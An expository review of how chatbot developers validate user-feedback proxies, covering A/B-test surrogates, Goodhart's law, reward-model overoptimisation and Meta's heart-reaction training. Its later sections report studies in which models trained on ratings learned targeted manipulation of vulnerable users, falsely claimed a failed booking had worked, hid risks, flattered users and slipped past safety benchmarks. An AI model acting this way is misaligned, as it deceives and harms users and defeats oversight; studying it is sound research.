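A company that has already run many long A/B tests can use them to check whether a signal predicts the long-term outcome. For each test, it plots the effect on the signal after two weeks against the effect on the outcome after several months, then fits a line to the points. Random assignment spreads busy and occasional users evenly across versions, apart from chance, so this method avoids the main weakness of logs. Proxy quality is also based on this kind of comparison.

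Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. They predicted the effect on day 55 from the effects on days 6 to 19, fitting each prediction only to past experiments whose early effects had followed a similar course. This was more accurate than predicting the average outcome under each version and subtracting one from the other, as a surrogate index does. (They had only group averages, so they could not test the index itself.)

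They also tested surrogacy and comparability together. If both hold and the relationships are linear, the effects of new versions should develop over time in the same way as ordinary activity. At DoorDash, the two patterns differed by far too much to attribute to chance (*p* = 0.00002).

This approach assumes that the next experiment resembles the earlier ones. The workshop participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for experiments of the same class, so a surrogate learned from notification tests could be very misleading for ranking tests. Similarly, a relationship learned from updates that made a chatbot faster may not hold for an update that makes it friendlier.

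Past experiments are also an unrepresentative sample. Companies usually stop a test early if the effect is very large, and they are especially quick to stop obviously bad ones, so the long tests that remain contain little evidence about seriously harmful changes. A company also needs at least as many long experiments as there are signals in its index, and Sigerson and colleagues report that many organisations have too few.

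### Why unrelated effects can look related

Fitting a line to past effects can make a useless signal look good. If the new version is identical to the old one in 100 tests, the group with the "new" version will still happen to contain more active users in some of them. Those users leave more hearts and stay longer, so both measured effects will be positive. In other tests, chance will make both negative. The fitted line will slope upwards even though the new version had no effect in any test.

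This problem is known as correlated measurement error. If *e* is the random error in a measured effect, the slope of the fitted line approaches

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\Delta_P,\Delta_O)+\text{Cov}(e_P,e_O)}{\text{Var}(\Delta_P)+\text{Var}(e_P)}$$

as the number of experiments grows. As before, *P* stands for the proxy and *O* for the outcome. Suppose the true effects are unrelated, so their covariance is zero. If both variances are 1 and the errors have a covariance of 0.5, the slope is 0.5/2 = 0.25. Running more tests of the same size only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Tests with ten times as many users do help, because they shrink the errors, and the slope falls to 0.05/1.1, or about 0.05.

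A developer can measure the problem by randomly shuffling users between the versions in past data, which removes any true effect, and plotting the results. Any slope that remains must come from shared error.

The developer can remove the shared error by randomly splitting each experiment's users into halves A and B, each containing people with the old version and people with the new one. It then measures the effect on the signal in A and the effect on the outcome in B. The true effects are the same in both halves, but an excess of busy users in A doesn't affect the measurement in B. The errors are therefore uncorrelated, and the slope for the useless signal is zero on average.

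The remaining noise in the signal still makes a good signal look weaker than it is. With half as many users, the error variance in the example doubles to 2. If the true slope is 0.6, the fitted one is 0.6/(1 + 2) = 0.2. The developer can correct this by measuring the signal's effect in both halves and dividing by the covariance between them:

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat\Delta_P^{A},\hat\Delta_O^{B})}{\text{Cov}(\hat\Delta_P^{A},\hat\Delta_P^{B})}$$

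The denominator now approaches the variance of the true effects, and the estimated slope approaches 0.6.

Splitting is possible only if the company has kept records for individual users. Tripuraneni and colleagues deal with the same problem by estimating the noise within each experiment and separating it from the true effects. Hartog and colleagues store only averages, and their theory assumes that the experiments are large enough to make the noise negligible. If the noise isn't negligible, their method may look more accurate than it is, because they score it against effects measured on the same users.

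### Groups of users for whom a signal fails

The playful chatbot that drove away its work users shows why an average across all users can mislead. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes checking a proxy separately in each group of users. The method counts a group as "fragile" in an experiment if the proxy moves one way in that group while the long-term outcome moves the other way across all users. The fragility rate is the share of all group-experiment pairs that are fragile.

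Amudala tried this on 80 simulated A/B tests built from two public datasets. In the advertising data, the best proxy had a fragility rate of 13%. In data from a short-video service, where the groups were five levels of user activity, the rate was 68%. Yet the proxy got the overall direction right in all 50 advertising tests and in 29 of the 30 video tests.

That last result is weak evidence for the proxy, because the true long-term effect was positive in exactly those 79 tests. A developer who launched every version without looking at any data would have done equally well. The high fragility rate is also hard to interpret. The video dataset has only 7,176 users, so some groups probably disagreed by chance, and Amudala did not correct for the number of comparisons. The definition of fragility also compares a group's proxy with everyone's outcome, so if a new version harms one group and the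 proxy correctly falls there, the method still counts the group as fragile.

Checking by group is still useful. A chatbot developer could compare each group's early signal with its later retention, for groups such as programmers, new users and people who ask for personal advice. A thumbs-up may well be a good guide to whether code works but not to whether someone should leave a partner.

### Long-running experiments

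A developer needs at least a few long experiments to validate any of these shortcuts. These experiments are ordinary A/B tests that run for months or years. The developer has to assume that the groups don't influence each other and that the difference between the versions stays the same throughout, but doesn't have to assume anything about how an early signal relates to the outcome.

Early measurements can greatly understate a long-term effect. In one Pandora experiment, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% at the end. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, so a test of a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening again took more than a year to stabilise,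 while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

Changes of sign seem to be much rarer. Most participants at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop did not consider them a common problem, and thought the public literature exaggerates them because they make interesting stories. Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. However, companies run few long experiments and have published little systematic evidence, so nobody knows how rare changes of sign are.

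The known cases are concentrated in a few kinds of change, including aggressive charging in games, some pricing experiments and changes to the quality or relevance of content. Bing's deliberately worsened search results and Facebook's removal of quality filters belong to the last kind. Cunningham and colleagues and Sigerson and colleagues report two similar cases, shown here beside the Facebook one:

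| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality filters | After one month, activity was higher | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook sent people only the notifications it judged relevant | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |

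In the first case, most of the impact came from removing the clickbait and "ad farm" filters. A developer who judged by early activity would have removed both filters, kept the tabloid videos and sent more notifications. All three would have been wrong even for a company that cared only about activity.

These accounts are second-hand and give little detail. Facebook's one-month result comes from an internal document and its two-year result from a 2023 book, and the size of the later decline is unclear. The YouTube result comes from an executive's account in another book. These sources are good evidence that reversals happen, but not of how often they happen.

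### Whether a chatbot's tone is such a change

None of these experiments varied a chatbot's tone, but there is good reason to think that a more flattering tone could produce the same pattern. Like clickbait, flattery pleases people immediately, and any harm comes later, when the advice fails or the praise starts to seem worthless. A two-week test might record the enthusiasm that Cheng and colleagues' participants felt for an agreeable model and miss a later loss of trust.

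The analogy with clickbait is imperfect because readers of clickbait find out within a minute that the article is poor, while someone who follows flattering advice may never learn that it was wrong. Retention might then stay high indefinitely. Other users notice flattery immediately and dislike it, so their early signals would already be negative. The risk of a misleading early result is probably greatest in conversations about personal problems and lowest in programming, where errors tend to show up quickly.

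It therefore seems sensible to allow a short test for an update that only makes a chatbot faster, and to require a longer one for an update that makes it warmer or more agreeable. Longer tests are difficult because developers replace their models within months. If one group keeps an old model for a year while everyone else receives each new release, the final difference reflects all the releases together. Sigerson and colleagues list such evolving treatments among the unsolved problems of long experiments.

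A developer interested in tone could get around this by holding only the tone constant. For example, it could instruct the model to be more agreeable with a random group of users, keep that instruction through every model release for a year, and give a comparison group the same models without it. The developer would have to check that the difference in tone persisted, since the instruction might affect successive models differently. It would also have to ask both groups how earlier advice had turned out.

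## What happens when a signal is optimised heavily

Developers usually test a signal's correlation with retention using models not trained on that signal. Training on the signal then changes which responses the model writes, and the correlation may not hold for the new responses.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a small numerical example. A model can give three answers to a prompt, and the reward is 60% true quality and 40% something irrelevant:

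| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Irrelevant score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The bad answer could be one that flatters the user shamelessly. Reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88 across the model's ordinary output, but this depends on the bad answer being rare. If a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, average quality rises from 0.74 for a single answer to 0.84 for the best of 4, then falls to 0.76 for the best of 16 and 0.47 for the best of 100. It falls because a larger batch is more likely to contain the bad answer, which always has the highest reward.

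*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the starting policy did. In the example, over-optimisation begins when the batch grows past 4, but quality doesn't drop below its starting level until the batch reaches about 20.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

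In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

The regressional form comes from noise and affects every inexact measure. A response may have a high predicted chance of a thumbs-up because it is good or because the classifier overrates it. The top-scoring response is usually both good and overrated, so it is worse than its score indicates, though still better than average.

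In the extremal form, optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which the developer observed the correlation. Most answers in a chatbot's logs may be slightly cold, so warmer ones earn more hearts and also serve people better. A policy trained on hearts can become much warmer than anything in the logs, and more warmth may then only irritate people. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that training moves the policy towards outputs that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that this form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be sharp.

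Causal failures occur when the developer raises the signal without improving the outcome. If satisfied users are more likely to leave a thumbs-up, then thumbs-ups correlate with satisfaction. But a chatbot that ends every answer by asking for a thumbs-up will collect more of them without making users more satisfied.

The adversarial form requires someone whose aims differ from the developer's. For example, people who want a chatbot to break its rules can praise it when it does, as some users in the LMSYS collection did. The policy itself can also become the adversary if it learns to influence the people who rate it.

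The boundaries of these categories are debatable. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one hardly seems to be what Goodhart had in mind. The second objection has some practical force, because a developer who faces only ordinary noise should still choose the option with the highest score and just expect its true value to be lower. In the other cases, further optimisation can be useless or harmful.

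### Picking the best of four responses

Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and a developer generates four responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If proxy and quality follow a joint normal distribution, the best of four proxy scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Expected quality is the correlation times that:

$$0.5 \times 1.03 \approx 0.51$$

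The developer gains about half a standard deviation of true quality, which is half the gain in proxy score. In this case, a larger batch never lowers expected quality. The best of 100 has an average proxy score of 2.51 and an expected quality of 1.25.

The same correlation of 0.5 can also be worth nothing. Let *T* be something about the conversation that the response can't affect, such as a cheerful topic or a generous user, and let

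$$\text{proxy} = T + e, \qquad \text{quality} = T + f$$

where *T*, *e* and *f* are independent and vary equally. Across conversations, the proxy and quality have a correlation of exactly 0.5. But all four candidates answer the same user about the same topic, so *T* is the same for all of them. The proxy ranks them by *e*, which is unrelated to quality, and the expected gain is zero.

A developer can tell these cases apart by measuring the correlation across several responses to the same prompt. User logs rarely contain the data for this, so the developer would have to show different users different responses to similar prompts, or pay people to judge several candidate responses.

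### Errors with heavy tails

The gain of half a standard deviation also depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when such errors are more common. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

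The KL penalty gives little protection against such errors, because a policy can earn a very high proxy reward while staying close to the starting model. Such a policy leaves nearly all its responses unchanged and very occasionally produces one with an enormous error. For example, let the chance of an error above *t* be 1/*t*², and let the policy raise that chance to 1/*t*. This adds at least one point to the average reward, since an error of at least *t* now occurs one time in *t*. Here is the KL cost, next to the cost of doing the same when errors follow a standard normal distribution:

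| Smallest error the policy seeks | How often it then occurs | KL cost, heavy tails | KL cost, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.14 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.04 | 50 |

Exploiting larger errors incurs more KL penalty per unit of reward when errors are normally distributed, but less when they are heavy-tailed, so with heavy tails the penalty favours the most extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that in the heavy-tailed case, for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy can reach the target within the limit while having no better true quality than the starting model. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty instead lets true quality rise without bound. Keeping only responses above a rising proxy threshold, with no KL penalty, has much the same effect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that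 if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality does, proxy and quality are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

Existing reward models seem safe from this particular failure. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, and their score distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for the text that would score highest with one of the models. A policy that used the best-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. However, both reward models were based on comparisons, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

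For user signals, this risk depends largely on the form of the reward. A predicted probability of a heart can't exceed 1, and a bounded reward rules out this kind of catastrophe. Raw session length and message counts have no such ceiling, and a few people use chatbots far more than everyone else, so heavy tails are more plausible there. But a bounded reward can still be over-optimised in the ordinary way, as in the three-answer example, where no reward exceeds 0.64.

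### The experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Developers need to know how far they can optimise a signal before quality starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and defined its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

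They used two methods: reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*, in which the proxy picks one of *n* responses. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the methods. In both, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains diminish. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. Halving β therefore doubles the best achievable gain and lets the policy move four times as far in KL divergence before quality declines. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using batches of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000.

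"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the shortfall in α mostly to regressional error and the downturn in β mostly to extremal error. Well-behaved noise alone can't explain a decline, because the gold score would still rise with the proxy score.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could gain more from them before quality fell. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference.

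Gao and colleagues also found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started better. Its quality still peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they suspect that this result is sensitive to their training settings.

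KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Best-of-*n* has a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.64 for four responses and only 10 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning diverged far more for the same gains. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

The experiment's main limitation for a developer who trains on user signals is that the gold model both supplied the labels and defined success. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can also differ from what people really want, a gap their experiment doesn't cover.

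### What later work confirms and revises

The curve seems to be general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, so skipping the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it either and may have made it worse.

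Aouad and colleagues add what Gao and colleagues could not pin down, which is how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. In their model, the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with KL divergence *K* from its starting point, trained on *M* comparisons, can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits what a policy can gain by moving a certain distance, even with a perfect proxy. For the best of four, *K* is 0.64 and the limit is 1.13σ, only a little above the 1.03σ that a perfect proxy would achieve. The second term limits what the data can support. If *p* is 0.001, then 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 6.4, and 30 million support about 11.

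The formula predicts no further gain beyond that distance, but it doesn't predict how far quality will fall. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-*n* and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning. They leave training an actual policy and studying human preferences to future work.

Optimising a proxy may not improve quality, even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a deliberately poor proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, all the surface features increased as intended and the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, but the true reward stayed near zero. A developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the run was very successful.

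Evidence from real people is scarcer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. The researchers had fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the ratings of everyone in the original study. In blind conversations, participants preferred the fine-tuned model to the same model without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was also more sycophantic, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user and more verbose, even though the models behind the original answers had been told to stay under 50 words.

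So ordinary preference training on real ratings can amplify these traits while people's immediate ratings improve. Kirk and colleagues didn't follow participants long enough to learn whether the traits did any harm. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that comparisons favouring agreement bias the reward model towards it, and that training the policy then magnifies the bias.

### Training on simulated users' approval

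In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a policy directly on users' ratings, which eliminated reward model error. Other language models, mostly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, simulated the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is safety-trained.

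In each round, the policy held a new batch of conversations. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and updated the policy with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. They repeated this until ratings stopped improving. There were four settings:

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage violence, drug use or theft |
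| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | No mention of the failure | To claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as gambling | A pleasant experience after taking it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the starting model almost never showed it outside the advice setting. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed the same problems.

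At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would appreciate a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users "gameable", or willing to reward harmful answers, and described these users in the chatbot's notes as gullible or dependent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges and to treat everyone else properly.

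This happens because a policy that can recognise the 2% gets higher ratings from them and loses nothing with the others. Only the top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up, so 2% of users could supply up to a third of the positive examples. The notes didn't have to mention gullibility either. In a version where half the users were gameable and differed from the rest only in liking red instead of blue, the policy learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another version, all users opened with identical messages, so the policy had to identify the gameable ones during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

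The obvious safeguards did poorly:

- Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which made the problem harder to notice.
- Removing conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, it stopped the policy from claiming false success. The policy learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.
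- Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed little or no change after training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores were indistinguishable from the original's.

Benchmark prompts rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a developer would have to examine conversations from the training distribution to find it. Reading the model's reasoning might not help much, because it usually contained arguments that the harmful advice was good for the user.

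In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, more labels made the proxy a closer copy of the gold reward. More labels wouldn't have helped in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, because the policy's reward was already the users' exact ratings, and the ratings themselves were the problem.

### Whether simulated users are easier to exploit

Real people may not reward such behaviour, and Williams and colleagues admit that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting the harmful choice always leads to a good experience. They reply that their argument holds if even a small minority of users rate some harmful answers highly, which seems plausible because people often give feedback before they learn the consequences. For example, someone may thank the chatbot for a ticket before finding out that it doesn't exist. They also cite an experiment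 by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right.

Comparisons of real and simulated users only partly support the objection. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's, and compared the user's actual reply with replies from language models playing the user. Four of the five simulators pushed back more often than real people did, although earlier studies had found simulators too cooperative and too slow to end conversations.

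The differences were largest when the assistant endorsed a claim that another language model had judged wrong. Real users objected to 12% of these endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, objected to 58%, often correcting the belief it was supposed to hold. Some simulators may therefore be harder to flatter than people on factual matters, and an experiment that used them would understate the risk. But Huang studied only users who replied, and not objecting isn't the same as giving a thumbs-up. Williams and colleagues also used older, weaker simulators and deliberately gave some of them gullible characters.

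Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but predicted individual judgements much less well than people's own earlier judgements did. They were also far more alike than real people, which suggests a different weakness. A trick that works on one simulated user will probably work on most of them, so a policy may learn it sooner than it would with real users.

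The experiment by Williams and colleagues is therefore good evidence that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it. Developers can't use it to estimate how many real users would reward manipulation, or how quickly a current model would find those users.

### Choosing between finished models and training on the signal

Release decisions optimise a proxy only lightly. If a developer chooses between two finished models by picking the one that scores higher on a proxy with a 0.5 correlation with quality, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.56, or 0.28 standard deviations in quality across candidates. The gain is small, but choosing between the models doesn't change either of them.

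Training optimises a signal much more heavily than a single choice between two models does. Han and colleagues trained for about 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128, choosing the best of four responses each time. If each item in a batch is one such choice, the run made about 1.28 million choices. A choice between two models carries at most one bit of information about the proxy, and a choice among four responses carries at most two, so the training run could absorb up to 2.56 million bits. Much of that information is repetitive, and the KL penalty limits how much the policy can change. But each round starts from a policy shaped by earlier rounds, so small preferences can accumulate.

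In Han and colleagues' best result, their heart classifier scored ten versions of Meta's assistant on a fixed set of prompts, and its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts in A/B tests. This is strong evidence that the classifier can rank models by how many hearts they will receive, but it is no evidence about satisfaction. None of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, but when the same classifier was used as a reward, the policy learned to repeat affectionate farewells.

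A release check is also much less useful when the model has been trained on the score used to check it. Suppose training in the three-answer example goes so far that the model always gives the bad answer. Its average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.64, so a developer who relied on that reward would approve the release, even though average quality had fallen from 0.74 to 0.4.

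## Two cases at Meta: heart reactions and character chatbots

Meta has published detailed accounts of two projects that used user signals to improve live chatbots. One team trained Meta AI, the company's general assistant, to earn more heart reactions. Another spent more than a year improving the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Both teams started from Llama models with 70 billion parameters and considered many of the same signals, but they reached different conclusions about how to use them.

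### Choosing the heart

Han and colleagues compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down as predictors of whether new Meta AI users stay. For each user, they computed the ratio of each reaction on the first day and checked whether the user was still active 8 to 14 days later. They then fitted a logistic regression for the odds of staying (the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving), adjusting for differences between users, including how many prompts each person wrote on the first day and how often they asked for images.

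A rise of ten percentage points in the heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, an odds ratio of 1.08. The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. An odds ratio of 1.08 corresponds to an increase in the chance of staying from 50% to 51.9%.

The team chose the heart because it had the strongest positive association with retention and because hearts tended to follow encouraging answers. The regression only modestly supports that choice. On its logarithmic scale, the heart's coefficient is 0.077 and the thumbs-down's is −0.073, so thumbs-down predicted retention almost as strongly. All three associations were statistically significant, but without confidence intervals it is unclear whether the heart predicts retention better than the thumbs-up. Adjusting for first-day prompts also removes only part of the difference between frequent and occasional users.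 People who already like the product when they arrive may leave more hearts and stay longer regardless of what the model writes.

The heart classifier was a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It took up to ten turns of conversation as input and was trained on one million examples. On 5,000 later conversations its AUROC was 0.85, meaning that it scored a response with a heart above one without 85% of the time. Those two responses usually come from different conversations, so the classifier can do well partly by recognising the kinds of chat that attract hearts. It gave high scores to emotional, empathetic messages and to farewells, and it distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers. Han and colleagues concluded that it would probably be useful only for tone and style.

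The correlation of 0.95 between the classifier's average scores and the change in live hearts comes from only ten models. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship is strong even at the low end. But this correlation covers only hearts, and the evidence linking hearts to retention still comes from the regression. The team cautions that retention is much harder to predict from responses, and advises against approving a release on the heart score alone because the score mainly captures positive tone.

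### Training on hearts

The team then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on hearts. In all three, a helpfulness reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons, had a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward model had a weight of 0.3. The heart classifier's weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

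| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in predicted heart rate | – | +18% | +33% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

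Heart reactions from live users rose less than the classifier predicted, as expected when models are trained on the classifier's scores. The shortfall was larger for the moderate model, but the estimate for that model is very uncertain. Even by the team's own calculation, its true gain could be anywhere from 0.7% to 18.7%.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages of a reward score mean little, because only the gap between two scores affects the reward model's preferences. If the scores are on the reward model's original scale, the aggressive model's gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time, and the moderate model's gap of 0.07 means about 52%. The aggressive model's loss is therefore moderate, but it is hard to reconcile with the team's claim in the introduction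 that training produced up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". They later call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable.

The safety result is inconclusive. Violations rose by 1.4 points with the smaller weight on hearts and did not rise further when the team tripled that weight. The team doesn't report how many prompts the test used, but if it used 1,000, the increase would be about one standard error.

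The most visible change in both heart-trained models was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Response length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Approval may be an especially poor guide in conversations about relationships, where Sharma and colleagues found disempowering answers unusually common and well rated.

### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

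Users often give a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The classifier learned this association, and the policy learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. In one example, a user greets the assistant, and the high-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. In another, the user types gibberish several times, and the aggressive model says goodbye each time.

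Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking in the aggressive model but not in the moderate one, because only the aggressive model repeated its farewells in this way. Their other measurements show that the moderate model had changed in the same direction, which a developer who looked only for absurd conversations would have missed. Its "bye" rate nearly tripled, an increase about 60% as large as the aggressive model's, with a third of the weight. Both models also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

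The word "bye" accounts for little of the gain in hearts. If adding it to a message doubled the chance of a heart, raising its frequency from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%, while the aggressive model gained 28%. Deleting every needless "bye" would therefore leave nearly all of the increase in place, along with whatever else the policy had learned about pleasing people as they leave.

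Ending conversations early can also raise the heart rate, which is the number of hearts divided by the number of messages. If people leave the same number of hearts but conversations become 22% shorter, the rate rises by 28%. For the moderate model's 9.7% increase, conversations would need to be only 9% shorter. Shorter conversations probably don't explain the whole increase, since the tone changed too, but the team doesn't report hearts per user or messages per user, either of which would help settle this.

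Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, recommend such a check when a change may greatly alter how often people use a product. They suggest testing the denominator as a separate measure. If the denominator has changed, the analyst can switch to a per-user measure.

### What the extra hearts would be worth in retention

The regression can be used to estimate how much retention the extra hearts should bring, if one assumes that hearts cause people to stay. The calculation depends on what the "heart ratio" is a ratio of, which the paper doesn't define. Suppose it is the share of messages that receive a heart. The aggressive model then raised it from 0.1% to 0.128%, or by 0.028 percentage points. The odds ratio of 1.08 is for a rise of ten points, about 360 times as large. The increase in the logarithm of the odds is therefore

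$$\frac{0.00028}{0.1}\times\ln(1.08)\approx 0.0002$$

If half of new users would have stayed anyway, retention rises from 50% to about 50.005%.

Suppose 100,000 new users each write ten messages on their first day. At the baseline rate they leave 1,000 hearts, and with the aggressive model they leave 1,280. If each of the 280 extra hearts comes from a different person, that person's heart ratio rises by ten percentage points and their chance of staying rises by 1.9 points, so about five more of the 100,000 users stay. An A/B test would need over a billion users per version to detect such a small effect reliably.

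This doesn't show that the training had no effect on retention. A warmer tone reaches everyone, including the great majority who never leave a heart, and so does an unwanted goodbye. The true effect could be much larger than five people in 100,000, in either direction. The sum only shows that the regression gives no reason to expect a noticeable gain. (If the ratio is instead the share of a user's reactions that are hearts, a different calculation applies, and the regression describes only people who react at all.)

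Meta could have tested directly whether the training affected retention, since it had already assigned users to the three models at random and its measure of retention takes two weeks. The team reports no retention result for the trained models and leaves retention as a signal for future work. Without that result, we can't rule out the surrogate paradox, in which hearts go up while retention goes down. The team acknowledges that the goodbyes may harm long-term engagement.

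### How certain the gain in hearts is

Even the increase in hearts is less certain than the published significance levels imply, because Han and colleagues tested the differences as if each prompt were an independent trial. With a million prompts per version and a baseline rate of 0.1%, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate model about 1,097 and the aggressive model about 1,280. Their test gives *p* = 0.034 for the moderate model and *p* = 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ for the aggressive one.

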